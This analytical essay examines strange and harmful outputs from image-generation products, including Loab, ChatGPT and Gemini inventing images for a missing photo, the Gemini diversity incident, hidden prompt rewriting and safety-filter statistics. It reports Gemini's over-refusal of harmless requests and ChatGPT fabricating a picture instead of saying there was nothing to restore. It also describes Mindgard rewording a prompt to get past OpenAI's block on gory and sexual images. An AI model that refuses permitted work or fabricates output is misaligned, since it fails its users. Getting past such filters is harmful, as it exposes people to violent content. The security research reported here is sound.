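Swanson next fed the pictures of Loab back into the model along with other pictures. The woman kept appearing, often in gory scenes, and Swanson said she sometimes came back after seeming to vanish. When Swanson told the story on Twitter that September, many readers treated Loab as a ghost inside the model. Swanson attributed the pattern to an "emergent statistical accident" that had placed the woman close to gruesome images in what the model had learned.

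The published pictures show that one model could produce a recurring face and that mixing it with other pictures often gave disturbing results. The face persisted largely because the model received it as part of its input. A trace too faint for a viewer to notice could also survive a round of mixing and grow stronger later, as faint marks did in the face-generating models of Alemohammad and colleagues.

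Nobody has been able to check the rest, because Swanson didn't name the model when the story spread and didn't publish the random seeds and other details needed to repeat the original steps. We therefore don't know how often the logo prompt produced the woman, or how many other negative prompts Swanson had tried without finding anything memorable. Nobody compared larger and smaller models either, so "emergent" in Swanson's phrase doesn't mean an ability that appeared with scale.

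### The missing photo of 2026

In May and June 2026, a much simpler trick produced strange pictures from the leading commercial products. Users asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photo but attached nothing. According to TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), a report from Taiwan, they told the system to fix the photo without asking questions or requesting another upload. The wording that spread online also suggested something was strange about the photo. ChatGPT often responded with surreal pictures, including a naked man with the head of a fish.

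Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* traces the discovery to a post on X by the artist Kris Kashtanova. The site ran its own tests on ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, with and without a blank white image, and got opposite results from the two products.

| Product | Nothing attached | Blank white image attached |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Replied that there was no image | Invented pictures |
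| Gemini | Invented pictures | Returned the same white image |

ChatGPT kept pointing out the missing image even when the tester insisted they had attached one. Given the blank image, it produced results that the tester called weird, "sometimes disgusting", and never really normal. Most of Gemini's inventions were odd but fairly harmless. The third was so disturbing that Android Authority decided not to publish it, and said it seemed to border on illegal.

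These results show that having to draw something doesn't fully explain the behaviour. An image model has to return a picture, but an image system doesn't, because its chat model can reply in words. ChatGPT and Gemini each handled one of the two inputs sensibly and failed on the other. ChatGPT's failure is easier to understand, because a blank image is still a file and a system that only checks for an attachment will let it through. It is harder to see why Gemini would return a blank image unchanged but invent a picture when it had no image.

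Other people had got pictures from ChatGPT with nothing attached, but Android Authority couldn't. OpenAI may already have changed the product, or the response may have varied between attempts or versions. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so we can't compare failure rates for the two products.

When the tester asked for an explanation, ChatGPT called its picture a "hallucinated scene" and agreed that it should have said there was nothing to restore. A chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Android Authority suspected that ChatGPT made up a picture because the user had told it to create an image and not to ask questions. This is plausible, because the right response to a missing photo is to ask for it. Without that option, a system trained to follow instructions had to either disobey the user or make something up.

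The hint that the photo was strange may explain much of what the pictures showed. Suppose one photo in a hundred is strange, and people are 20 times as likely to describe a strange photo this way as an ordinary one. By Bayes' rule, the hint alone raises the chance that the missing photo is strange from 1% to about 17%. If the system amplifies the hint as guidance with w = 2 does, the chance rises to about 80%.

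We don't know whether ChatGPT uses guidance. OpenAI (2025) called GPT-4o's image generator autoregressive, and engineers can apply the same formula to that kind of generator by using it on the scores for each possible next token. OpenAI has not said whether its newer image models work this way. With or without guidance, a request that calls an unseen photo strange can lead any system to draw something strange.

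### Creativity, poor control or an obvious hint

People soon cited the pictures as evidence in an older argument. An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon saw them as real creativity that is normally suppressed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took them as a sign of how poorly people understand and control these models. Sceptics thought the system had remixed internet memes or merely done what the wording implied.

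The idea of suppression has some support. Companies train their models to produce pictures that people like, and training on a reward can narrow the range of results, as He and colleagues found with legible text. An unusual request might therefore be a form of elicitation, bringing out pictures that ordinary requests no longer produce.

But the model had the same weights as for every other user, so the pictures show how the trained model responds to an unusual input, not what it would draw without its training. Image models also don't always produce stranger pictures when the input gives them little information. The drawing and captioning loops of Hintze and colleagues drifted towards lighthouses and palatial interiors. Those loops used older models in a different arrangement, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it points to the wording of the request, rather than the lack of a photo,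 as the source of the strangeness.

Whether the results deserve to be called creative depends partly on how new they are. In Kamb and Ganguli's patchwork theory, a picture can be both a remix and new. The fish-headed man is not an especially new idea, however. René Magritte painted a creature with the front half of a fish and human legs in 1934. Odd, badly lit snapshots with no explanation are also a familiar joke online, and a similar image would be a reasonable guess at a photo that its owner calls strange.

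The sceptics' two explanations are compatible, since the wording can select a type of picture and the training data can supply the details. To test this, someone could send the same request many times with the hint and many times without it, then count the strange pictures. If both versions produced strange pictures equally often, the sceptics would need another explanation. The viral pictures can't replace such a count, because people were more likely to post the fish-headed man than a dull family portrait.

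Even if the sceptics are right about the content, they haven't explained why ChatGPT and Gemini produced a picture at all. Lambert's reading explains this better. Two of the most widely used AI products failed to detect an obvious problem with their input, and they failed in opposite ways. That is good evidence of poor control, which doesn't imply a new ability.

### Violent and sexual results

Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, slightly altered the shared request. In June 2026 the BBC reported that the altered version led ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised pictures, although the request named no subject. The BBC saw some of the results, which included a man with a severe head injury, a dead woman covered in blood, and a frightened woman who had been tied up. Others involved nudity. All the people in them were AI-generated adults.

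Mindgard had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. Its researchers believed OpenAI then tried to block the request, but they easily got round the block. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard found that further small changes still produced worrying pictures.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was most concerned that an innocent-looking instruction had led to such content. Critics of the research replied that a request can suggest disturbing content without naming any, and that a system responding to a request isn't acting spontaneously. They have a point about the cause, because people looking for failures had altered the wording, and nothing about this suggests that ChatGPT produces violent pictures unprompted.

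This doesn't excuse the product. OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT exclude extreme gore and erotica except in suitable contexts, such as news or science. OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) describes a check on the finished picture before the user sees it. That check should have stopped these pictures, whatever led the system to create them. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, an error inside the system became a failure because no later part caught it.

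Jim Nightingale, the Mindgard researcher who found the problem, believed that the pictures reflected the training data and were tied to real images. Violent pictures in the training data would make such results easier to produce. But a generated picture doesn't prove that the training set contained one like it, because image models can combine things they have only seen separately, as Okawa and colleagues' model did when it drew a small blue triangle. For the same reason, removing every violent photograph from the training data might not remove the ability to draw violence.

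By September, OpenAI had released ChatGPT Images 2.5. Its system card lists a check that the April card did not, in which the system examines the request and any attached pictures together to detect harmful edits. OpenAI also now says the model that monitors inputs and outputs is trained to consider the intent behind a prompt. Both changes could help with requests whose words look harmless on their own, but the card doesn't mention the missing-photo episode, and OpenAI hasn't linked either change to it.

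### Chat model or image model?

If a user asks ChatGPT to restore a missing photo and it returns the man with the head of a fish, the idea for him could have come from either the chat model or the image model.

The chat model may have added the fish-headed man when it rewrote the request, since a request to restore an unknown photo is hard to pass on without describing the photo. If it wrote "an old snapshot of a naked man with a fish's head", the image model only drew what the prompt described, as it did with the people in the potato kingdom. The language model would then have invented the man, and we would learn very little from him about the image model's defaults.

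Alternatively, the chat model may have passed on the request mostly unchanged. The image model would then have received an instruction to restore a strange photo but nothing to restore, and the fish's head would have come from the image model's own associations. The formulas for guidance and restoration would help explain what the picture shows only in this case.

OpenAI's published tests show how much the language side of the system can change the content of a picture. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden images to compare the standard mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 with its thinking mode, in which a reasoning model works on the request first. Before any filtering, 22.0% of the pictures from the standard mode broke the rules, compared with 6.7% from the thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to the thinking model's training, which teaches it to turn harmful requests into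 safe ones. The language side can presumably also add content that the user didn't request.

ChatGPT titled one of Mindgard's pictures "Grim crime scene aftermath", which is a small clue to which model invented the scene. If the chat model based the title on the prompt it had just written, it had invented the crime scene before the image model drew anything. But it may have written the title afterwards to describe the finished picture, and the BBC's account doesn't make the order clear.

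The system may also have drawn on the user's past. In *June 2026 (Theme: Through Time)*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user notes that on 5 May OpenAI improved ChatGPT's memory for paying subscribers so that it could make better use of earlier conversations and, where available, files and a connected Gmail account. The user says they tested this by accident with a very simple image prompt. A prompt with little content leaves plenty of room for such material to influence the image. But memory is unlikely to be the main cause of the missing-photo pictures, because many different people got similarly bizarre results.

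In some systems, the chat model and the image model may be the same model. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator as part of the language model, so one network could both generate the idea of the fish's head and draw it. The card for Images 2.0, however, describes requests that pass through checks and are then sent to an image model, which implies that someone could inspect what was sent.

Developers can already read the rewritten prompt outside ChatGPT, because OpenAI's programming interface for its image tool includes it in the reply. A developer could send the missing-photo request a hundred times and read what the chat model wrote each time. If many of those prompts described fish-headed men, the chat model probably introduced them. If the prompts only repeated the request, the image model probably did. The result might not apply to ChatGPT, though, because it may use different hidden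 instructions from the programming interface.

No public evidence settles the question for the pictures people shared in May and June. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen the prompts ChatGPT sent to its image model, and Google has not published the equivalent prompts for Gemini.

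## Hidden prompt rewriting and the Gemini pictures of 2024

The prompts behind the fish-headed man are still secret, but the public has learned about hidden prompts in other image systems, sometimes because part of the prompt appeared as text in the picture.

### One request in two versions

Suppose a user types "an old man reading a newspaper in a park". The request leaves open the man's face, his clothes, the decade and the country, so the rewriter fills in some of these before the image model runs. OpenAI published two DALL·E 3 prompts that could have come from a request like this. One describes an elderly gentleman with tan skin and thinning grey hair, in mid-century clothes, absorbed in his newspaper. The other is identical except that the man is described as Japanese.

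| Stage | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| User | An old man, a newspaper, a park |
| Rewriter | Tan skin, thinning grey hair, mid-century clothes, a calm mood and, in one version, Japanese ancestry |
| Image model | Everything the prompt still leaves open, such as the light and the blurred background |

The image model receives a single description that doesn't mark which words came from the user. In OpenAI's pictures, the word "Japanese" changed the scenery behind the man as well as his ancestry. A user who saw only the second picture might think the image model tended to set scenes in Japan.

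Added words can also affect people they don't describe. In another of OpenAI's examples, a woman plays the violin beside a man with a guitar. When the prompt called the man Asian, the model tended to make the violinist look Asian too, but calling him African had no such effect. Whoever writes the rewriter's instructions therefore can't predict the picture from the words alone.

### Words that appeared on signs

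OpenAI had been changing requests for pictures of people since DALL·E 2. In July 2022, its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a new technique for prompts such as "firefighter", which describe a person without giving a race or gender. In the company's own tests, users were 12 times more likely to say the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI said it applied the technique "at the system level", but did not explain how it worked.

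According to *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022), the change came from edits to users' prompts, a technique that "did not fix the model but the user". The paper describes an experiment that Andy Baio posted on Twitter on the day of the announcement. Baio gave DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells", and some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "Africa" and "Asian". He concluded that OpenAI was adding these words to some prompts. A user who only compared pictures from before and after the change could easily have concluded instead that OpenAI had improved the sampler or retrained the model.

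Others got similar results. New Scientist's *AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'* (2022) reports that Richard Zhang of Adobe Research asked for "a person holding a sign that says" and got a Black woman whose sign said "BLACK". If the system had added "black" to the end of the prompt, that word could have both described the person and completed the sign's text. A request for a stick figure in front of a sign produced a man above the caption "BLACK MALE".

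These signs are good evidence because DALL·E 2's lettering was usually gibberish. Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told New Scientist that image models rarely produced coherent text that wasn't in the prompt. An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" prompts, with weights based on the world's population.

Without that confirmation, the signs would have shown that the system added words to some prompts, but not how often, because a word added in the middle of a prompt may change the person in the picture without appearing as lettering. The signs also couldn't show whether OpenAI had changed the model's training at the same time.

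### DALL·E 3's tuned instructions

With DALL·E 3, a chat model wrote the whole prompt, so OpenAI could put its policy for drawing people into the chat model's hidden instructions, in ordinary language. OpenAI had vague requests rewritten because more detail made the pictures more interesting and because the image model's defaults were narrow. DALL·E 3 drew mostly white, young and female people, tended towards a Western point of view, and could produce very similar pictures each time it received the same vague prompt.

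Even a moderate default can look like a fixed rule when users see only a few pictures. If a model draws a white veterinarian 80% of the time, four independent portraits will all show white veterinarians about 41% of the time. Specifying different people in the prompts avoids this without retraining the image model.

OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriter. It tried the chat model with its original instructions and with instructions tuned to make the people in the images more varied. It also tested having another language model revise the rewritten prompt.

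| Chat model's instructions | No second step | Second step by GPT-4 | Second step by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

The scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent what OpenAI considered ideal behaviour. OpenAI tested whether the rewriter added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and how varied its choices were. It warned that the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, so 64.0 doesn't mean that 64% of users got a suitable picture.

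Tuning the instructions raised the score by 3.2 points, a second step alone raised it by more than 10, and the best combination raised it by 16.3. OpenAI launched DALL·E 3 with tuned instructions but no second step because of the effects on speed, performance and user experience. It gave up about four-fifths of the possible improvement, and so knowingly accepted some of the rewriter's remaining weaknesses.

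OpenAI called the addition of specific details "grounding", and admitted to "over-grounding" in early versions. The rewriter sometimes changed details the user had typed, added people to a scene, or gave human features to non-human characters, as in the potato kingdom. OpenAI also conceded that its choices might not match the population of "every, or even any" particular culture or region. It published these warnings in October 2023, four months before Google had to explain a similar problem.

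Rewriting can also give worse results to users who know exactly what they want. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a study in which 1,891 people wrote more than 18,000 prompts. When they had to reproduce a target picture, automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. This result is about rewriting in general, so it doesn't show how much harm the demographic additions did.

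### "Ethnically ambiguous" Homer Simpson

The new rewriter's words soon appeared in pictures as well. Know Your Meme's *Ethnically Ambiguous AI Prompt Injection* collects examples from DALL·E 3 and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. At the end of September 2023, a user asked DALL·E 3 for a cross between a knight and an astronaut, and the picture included a garbled version of the phrase "ethnically ambiguous". Other versions appeared in a picture of the rapper Drake being chased by a bear and in a cartoon of Charlie Brown meeting a president.

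In November, someone asked for Homer Simpson surrounded by swords and got a picture containing the words "Ethinically Ambigaus". The user had no idea where the words came from. Homer is a yellow cartoon character, so a note about his ethnicity served no purpose. This looks like another case of over-grounding.

Some of these requests included an empty speech bubble or caption, but the knight and Homer Simpson prompts did not. DALL·E 3 was better at lettering than DALL·E 2, so it may have been more likely to draw a stray phrase as text. The same unusual phrase appeared under very different requests, which points to a shared instruction. The spelling mistakes probably came from the image model, so a single strange caption could combine a product setting with a weakness in the trained network.

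In December 2023, the researcher Derek Leben obtained what appeared to be ChatGPT's hidden instructions. According to an account by Leben and Vincent Conitzer, cited in Popular AI, the instructions required the chat model to specify people's gender and ancestry, and to choose different ancestries with "EQUAL probability". DALL·E 2's policy had instead been to follow the world's population. Leben and Conitzer reported that the rule was gone a month later.

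### Google's three weeks

Google added image generation to its Gemini app in early February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Later that month, strange historical pictures spread on social media. NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* mentions Black Founding Fathers of the United States, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier from the Nazi era. Users also found that Gemini often wouldn't draw white people when asked.

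On 21 February, Jack Krawczyk, who worked on Gemini, acknowledged the historical errors. He said Google would continue to show a variety of people for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, but would adjust its approach to historical ones. The next day Google paused all pictures of people in Gemini.

The company published its explanation on 23 February. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave two causes:

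- Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong.
- Over time, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

The first cause accounts for the soldiers and popes, and the second for the refusals. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* instead attributed both problems to prompt rewriting. But rewriting a prompt normally changes the picture rather than causing a refusal, so it makes sense to look for a separate cause for the refusals.

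On 26 February, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said the feature should return within a few weeks, according to Reuters' *Google aims to relaunch Gemini AI image tool in a few weeks* (2024). The following day, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised a better launch process and more thorough testing.

### How a blanket rule goes wrong

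Simple arithmetic shows why the historical errors were so common. Suppose the rewriter gives a person ancestry a with probability q(a), whatever the user asked for, and let p(a | r) be the probability that would suit request r. Many ancestries suit a person walking a dog, so a broad q(a) may be close enough. For a medieval English king, p(a | r) is almost entirely on one ancestry, but the rewriter still uses q(a), so it often picks an ancestry that doesn't fit.

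If the rule picks one of five ancestries with equal probability and only one fits the king, 80% of the pictures will be wrong. A user who asks for four pictures will see at least one wrong king 99.8% of the time. Google hasn't published its rule, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that such errors don't require a rare accident or an unusual prompt.

Under this rule, a tester who requested pictures of three historical figures of this kind would have less than a 1% chance of getting three suitable ones. Either nobody at Google tried such requests before the launch, or the people who saw the results didn't consider them serious enough to stop it.

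*The Gemini Incident Continues*, an essay published on the forum LessWrong soon after the pause, makes much the same argument, that anyone who adds a diversity instruction to every request, whether or not it makes sense there, should be able to predict the result. The essay calls Google's explanation "highly disingenuous", partly because it doesn't account for how the company could have missed the problem.

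### Was it rewriting or training?

Google's explanation doesn't mention rewritten prompts, and the idea that Gemini used them comes from outside the company. Ars Technica's *Google's hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) reported that Gemini seemed to add terms such as "South Asian" or "non-binary" before it sent a request to the image model. One source was an X user who claimed to have persuaded Gemini to describe its instructions. A chatbot can invent such a description, but Ars Technica found this one consistent with how hidden instructions usually work.

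Some users said the unfinished-sign trick also worked on Gemini. Legible ancestry terms on Gemini's signs would be better evidence than the chatbot's description of itself, because they would show what had reached the image model. But the best-documented signs come from DALL·E 2, and OpenAI's confirmation applies only to its own system, so it makes rewriting in Gemini plausible but doesn't prove it.

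Raghavan wrote only that Google had "tuned" the feature, which could mean that it changed the instructions, the weights or both. OpenAI has used "tuning" for editing its chat model's instructions, which leaves the weights unchanged. NPR described Google's mistake as a "fine-tuning" error, which would normally mean a change to the weights.

A sign with an added word on it would show that the word was in the prompt, but it couldn't rule out a change in training. The image model might also have learned to draw more varied people without added words in the prompt. Outsiders would have needed to send the users' original words directly to Imagen 2, bypassing Gemini's chat model, to see what pictures those words produced.

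We know even less about the refusals. Imagen 2 makes pictures, so the chat model or a filter must have produced the written refusals. Google says the model became more cautious "over time", but a model's weights don't change by themselves. Someone must have trained it further, rewritten its instructions or altered another part of the system, and Google hasn't said which.

### Bug, blunt policy or misalignment

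At a conference in Barcelona, Hassabis called the attempt to show a range of people a "well-intended" feature that Google had applied "too bluntly", according to Mobile World Live's *Google AI expert tackles inappropriate images and bad actors*. That description fits the historical pictures best, because Google openly wanted variety, defended it for ordinary requests even during the controversy, and admitted failing to make exceptions.

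Critics suspected that Google had also wanted the historical pictures, or at least had not minded them. Citing interviews with employees, Solana (2024) says in *Google's Culture of Fear* that Google knew before the launch that its approach to diversity was harming Gemini's performance. If so, the decision to launch was a bigger failure than the instruction. However, the article is openly hostile to Google's culture, and outsiders can't check the interviews. *The Gemini Incident Continues* assumes that Google partly failed to realise what the system was producing and partly misjudged how people would react. That seems more likely than a plan to put diverse soldiers in Nazi uniforms, which would have served none of Google's stated aims.

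The historical pictures also count as a configuration bug if they came from the rewriter's instructions, because Google says it didn't intend them. But "bug" suggests a malfunction. If the outside reports are right, the rewriter added variety as instructed and the image model drew what the prompt described, so the specification was wrong, in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues.

Before Google could repair the system, it had to decide which requests should produce a range of people, whereas an engineer who corrects a typing mistake already knows what the program should do. Many cases are harder to decide than that of a medieval king. A Viking in a children's cartoon might reasonably look like anyone, but a Viking in a history textbook probably shouldn't.

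The third description is a failure of alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. Krawczyk used the term when he described Google's corrections as "part of the alignment process", and critics used it against Google. *The Gemini Incident Continues* discusses the argument that if Google didn't intend these pictures, the problem is more serious than political bias, because one of the world's largest technology companies couldn't get its own product to carry out a fairly simple wish.

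This argument is stronger for the refusals. Google wanted Gemini to avoid violent and sexual pictures, but Gemini also rejected harmless requests, which suggests that a general aim had led to behaviour nobody wanted. In the case of the historical pictures, the rule Google had set probably did not match its purpose. Gemini did not need aims of its own to produce either fault, and Google could stop both by switching off pictures of people.

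The essay also suggests a fix in which the chat model first estimates how often a trait would normally appear in the requested setting, then writes the prompt accordingly. In the notation above, this replaces the fixed rule q(a) with an estimate of p(a | r). The essay's guess is that this would work about 99% of the time for a modest amount of extra computing. OpenAI's scores give the idea some support, since a second rewriting step improved the prompts considerably, but they also show why a company in a hurry might leave it out.

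Better prompt rewriting wouldn't change the image model's defaults. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford called OpenAI's 2022 technique a "sticking plaster" that made the system seem less biased. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* leaves open whether changes to prompts will be enough, or whether developers can directly address the lack of diversity in the training data.

### Why "emergent" fits poorly

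The errors in Gemini's historical pictures follow directly from a rule that adds variety without considering the context, and OpenAI had already described the risks of over-grounding. Hassabis called the pictures an example of the unexpected outcomes that come with advanced AI, and NPR similarly wrote that even the engineers of such tools can't always predict their results. Both statements are true of image models in general, but the Gemini pictures are a poor example of this unpredictability.

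The pictures also don't show a new ability. Drawing a dark-skinned soldier in a 1943 uniform requires a model to combine two familiar features, as the small models of Okawa and colleagues did with colours and shapes. The surprise was that Gemini produced this combination when the user hadn't asked for it.

Hidden additions to prompts seem to depend more on product policy than on the size or quality of the model. They appeared in systems from different companies that used different image models. OpenAI had added such words to prompts for DALL·E 2, which was less capable than Imagen 2, and in December 2023 Ars Technica had noticed what looked like the same practice in Meta's image generator. If the choice had emerged from scale, we would expect to see it in larger models and not in smaller ones.

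### What users can see in 2026

Popular AI lists several complaints about added characteristics from before and after the Gemini episode. In January 2024, a developer asked DALL·E 3 for a picture of a child named Kate making pizza with friends, and the rewriter gave the children five different ethnic backgrounds. In September 2025, a user of Adobe's Firefly complained of unwanted mixtures of people in historical illustrations, despite explicit instructions. Neither report shows how common the problem was. Under OpenAI's March 2025 policy for GPT-4o's image generator, the system should follow users' explicit preferences about the people in a picture.

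Developers can now check some of this by reading the rewritten prompt that OpenAI returns with each picture. If that prompt mentions a child's ancestry and the user didn't, the rewriter added it. If it doesn't specify ancestry, the image model probably chose it.

Google Cloud gives its Imagen customers more control. They can switch the rewriter off, although Google warns that this may make the pictures worse or less faithful to the request. In Google's web console, they can also ask for a rewritten prompt, then read and edit it before generating a picture. This would let a textbook publisher remove an unsuitable detail before the image model received it.

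Google's programming interface returns the rewritten prompt only if the original was under 30 words, so customers who write long, careful descriptions, and have the most to lose from an unwanted change, get no record of what the rewriter did. Neither company's developer guide includes the rewriter's instructions on what to add, so a developer can see that it gave Kate's friends five backgrounds but not the rule it followed.

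## What the model can do and what the product lets through

Prompt rewriting changes the request that reaches the image model. Filters and access rules determine whether the user gets a picture, and a company can tighten or relax them without changing the model's weights.

### What one more layer costs

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, it warned that the new abilities brought new risks. To stop a forbidden picture, the chat model could refuse to call the image tool, classifiers could block the request, and further checks could withhold the finished picture.

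OpenAI tested what the chat model's refusals added to the two blocking layers, using thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the system's safeguards. Adding the refusals raised the system's score for avoiding unsafe output from 0.955 to 0.971, but lowered its score for not refusing acceptable requests from 0.941 to 0.856. OpenAI repeated the comparison on conversations it had generated automatically and on prompts that reflected real-world use.

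| Test set | Chat model refusals | Forbidden output | Acceptable requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Left out | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Outside testers | Included | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Generated automatically | Left out | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Generated automatically | Included | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Left out | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Real-world scenarios | Included | 6.8% | 0.7% |

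In the testers' conversations, the refusals prevented 16 failures per thousand, just over a third of those the blocking layers had missed. They also turned away another 85 acceptable requests per thousand. If both rates are calculated over the whole set, the product lost more than five acceptable pictures for every forbidden one it prevented.

OpenAI may instead have calculated each rate only over the requests it applies to. The exchange then depends on how many requests are harmful. If that share is h, the number of acceptable pictures lost for each forbidden one avoided is

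0.085 · (1 − h) / (0.016 · h)

This gives about 5 when half of all requests are harmful, and about 526 when only one in a hundred is.

The second number is too pessimistic for everyday use, because ordinary requests look less suspicious than the ones the testers wrote. On the real-world prompts, the refusals stopped only three more acceptable requests per thousand and prevented about three failures per thousand. The wrongful refusals therefore mostly affect people whose harmless requests resemble an attack, such as someone illustrating a history of war crimes.

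OpenAI chose the prompts behind the table's 7.1% from across its safety categories, so sensitive subjects probably come up far more often in them than in everyday requests for things like birthday cards and logos. The figure therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT pictures in general broke the rules.

### Sexualised pictures that nobody requested

Filters can also hide a model's default behaviour. OpenAI found in 2023 that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew suggestive pictures in response to harmless prompts, including one about a person enjoying a picnic in a park. This happened with both sexes, but was most noticeable in pictures of women. The prompts didn't specify clothing or pose, and the model sometimes drew a sexualised figure by default.

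OpenAI used several measures against it, including changes to the training data, but put much of its effort into a classifier that checked finished pictures. OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training pictures by whether a text filter had flagged their prompts. Many of these labels were wrong, because a prompt that looks unsafe can still produce a harmless picture. OpenAI then relabelled the pictures with a Microsoft image-checking service, after people had examined 1,024 of them to choose a suitable cutoff.

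OpenAI trained the classifier to notice pictures that were harmless apart from one small area by pasting racy pictures over a fifth of the area of harmless ones. It also pasted harmless pictures into the same places, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just by spotting that something had been pasted in.

Of 64 difficult pictures, the original classifier caught one and the retrained version caught 41. The retrained version still checked only a square from the middle of each picture. When OpenAI had it check both ends as well, it caught 50. That last improvement came entirely from a setting, with no change to the weights of either the image model or the classifier. A user who noticed fewer racy pictures might have concluded that DALL·E 3 had learned not to make them.

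At launch, 0.7% of the prompts in OpenAI's test still led to racy or borderline pictures that the prompts hadn't requested, even with the sampler steering away from flagged pictures. OpenAI had chosen prompts that looked innocent but might produce such pictures. Some came from early users, and GPT-4 wrote others because natural examples were hard to find. The figure therefore doesn't describe ordinary use, and we can't tell how far the rate fell because there is no matching figure for the early version.

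The 0.7% figure also does not measure the tendency in the image model itself. The steering began only after the model had drawn a picture that the classifier flagged, so OpenAI evidently expected the launched model to keep drawing some such pictures.

### Before and after the filters

OpenAI's April 2026 comparison of the standard and thinking modes of ChatGPT Images 2.0 used prompts designed to break its rules. It also separated what the model drew from what the product would have shown. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI then worked out which forbidden pictures its prompt check and image check would have caught.

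| Images 2.0 | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 | 222 |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Missed by both checks | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all generated | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The two checks overlap, but each catches many of the forbidden pictures the other misses. In standard mode, the image check missed 87 forbidden pictures, and the prompt check caught 60 of those (69%), not far below the 77% it caught overall.

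Thinking mode produced less than a third as many forbidden pictures per attempt as the other mode, but almost the same share of attempts would have delivered one to the user. The filters caught a smaller proportion of thinking mode's forbidden pictures, probably because the reasoning step had already made the most obvious requests harmless, leaving the subtler ones. Someone who compared only the released pictures would conclude that the two modes behaved alike.

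If a fault had disabled both checks in standard mode, users would have seen 685 forbidden pictures from these same prompts instead of 27, a 25-fold increase with no new training. A sudden run of shocking pictures can therefore come from a broken filter that exposes a capability the model already had.

In September 2026, OpenAI tested the two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0. It again used prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures.

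| Model | Forbidden pictures shown, all categories | Forbidden pictures shown, sexual content |
|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 2.07% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 0.52% |

Images 2.0 had let through 0.9% in April's test, so the prompts, the grading or the safeguards must have differed. Comparing numbers from different cards is therefore unreliable, even for the same product.

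OpenAI reports that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown, overall or by category, was statistically significant. In the sexual category, Sunburst's reported rate is a quarter of that of its predecessor, Images 2.0, but the percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one picture for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. If Images 2.0 also failed on the one prompt that Sunburst failed, the two models would differ on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour. A split that one-sided would happen a quarter of the time even if neither model were better.

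Sunburst produced a safe picture for only 10.4% of the sexual prompts, the same share as Images 2.0. The safeguards blocked 89.1% for Sunburst and 87.6% for Images 2.0. Some of those blocks may have come before the model drew anything, so we can't count every block as a picture it would have made. Still, the low leak rate in this category depends almost entirely on blocking, rather than on the model turning such requests into something harmless.

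These rates apply to requests that resemble the test prompts, not to all of the 4 billion pictures that people make each week with OpenAI's tools. A leak rate of 1% across all of them would mean 40 million forbidden pictures a week. If only one request in 10,000 resembled the test prompts, the same rate would mean 4,000.

### Refusals that don't depend on ability

A refusal can be as misleading as an image that should have been blocked. When GPT-4o's image generator launched, OpenAI didn't allow users to edit realistic pictures of children, so a classifier estimated whether each uploaded picture showed a child or an adult. OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 pictures, including 1,113 realistic pictures of children and 919 of adults.

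The classifier recognised 97% of the children but only about 78% of the adults. One in five of the pictures it labelled as children, about 270 in this test, showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. A young-looking adult might therefore have been unable to get their portrait edited in ChatGPT, although the model could edit an older friend's.

OpenAI also added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist, because the model could imitate some artists when a prompt named them. The rule depends on whether the artist is alive, not on what the network learned from the artist's work.

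OpenAI relaxed its rules on public figures at the same launch. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the launch "a new high-water mark for us in allowing creative freedom". The generator was more capable than DALL·E 3, but "allowing" refers to a decision about what people could do with it.

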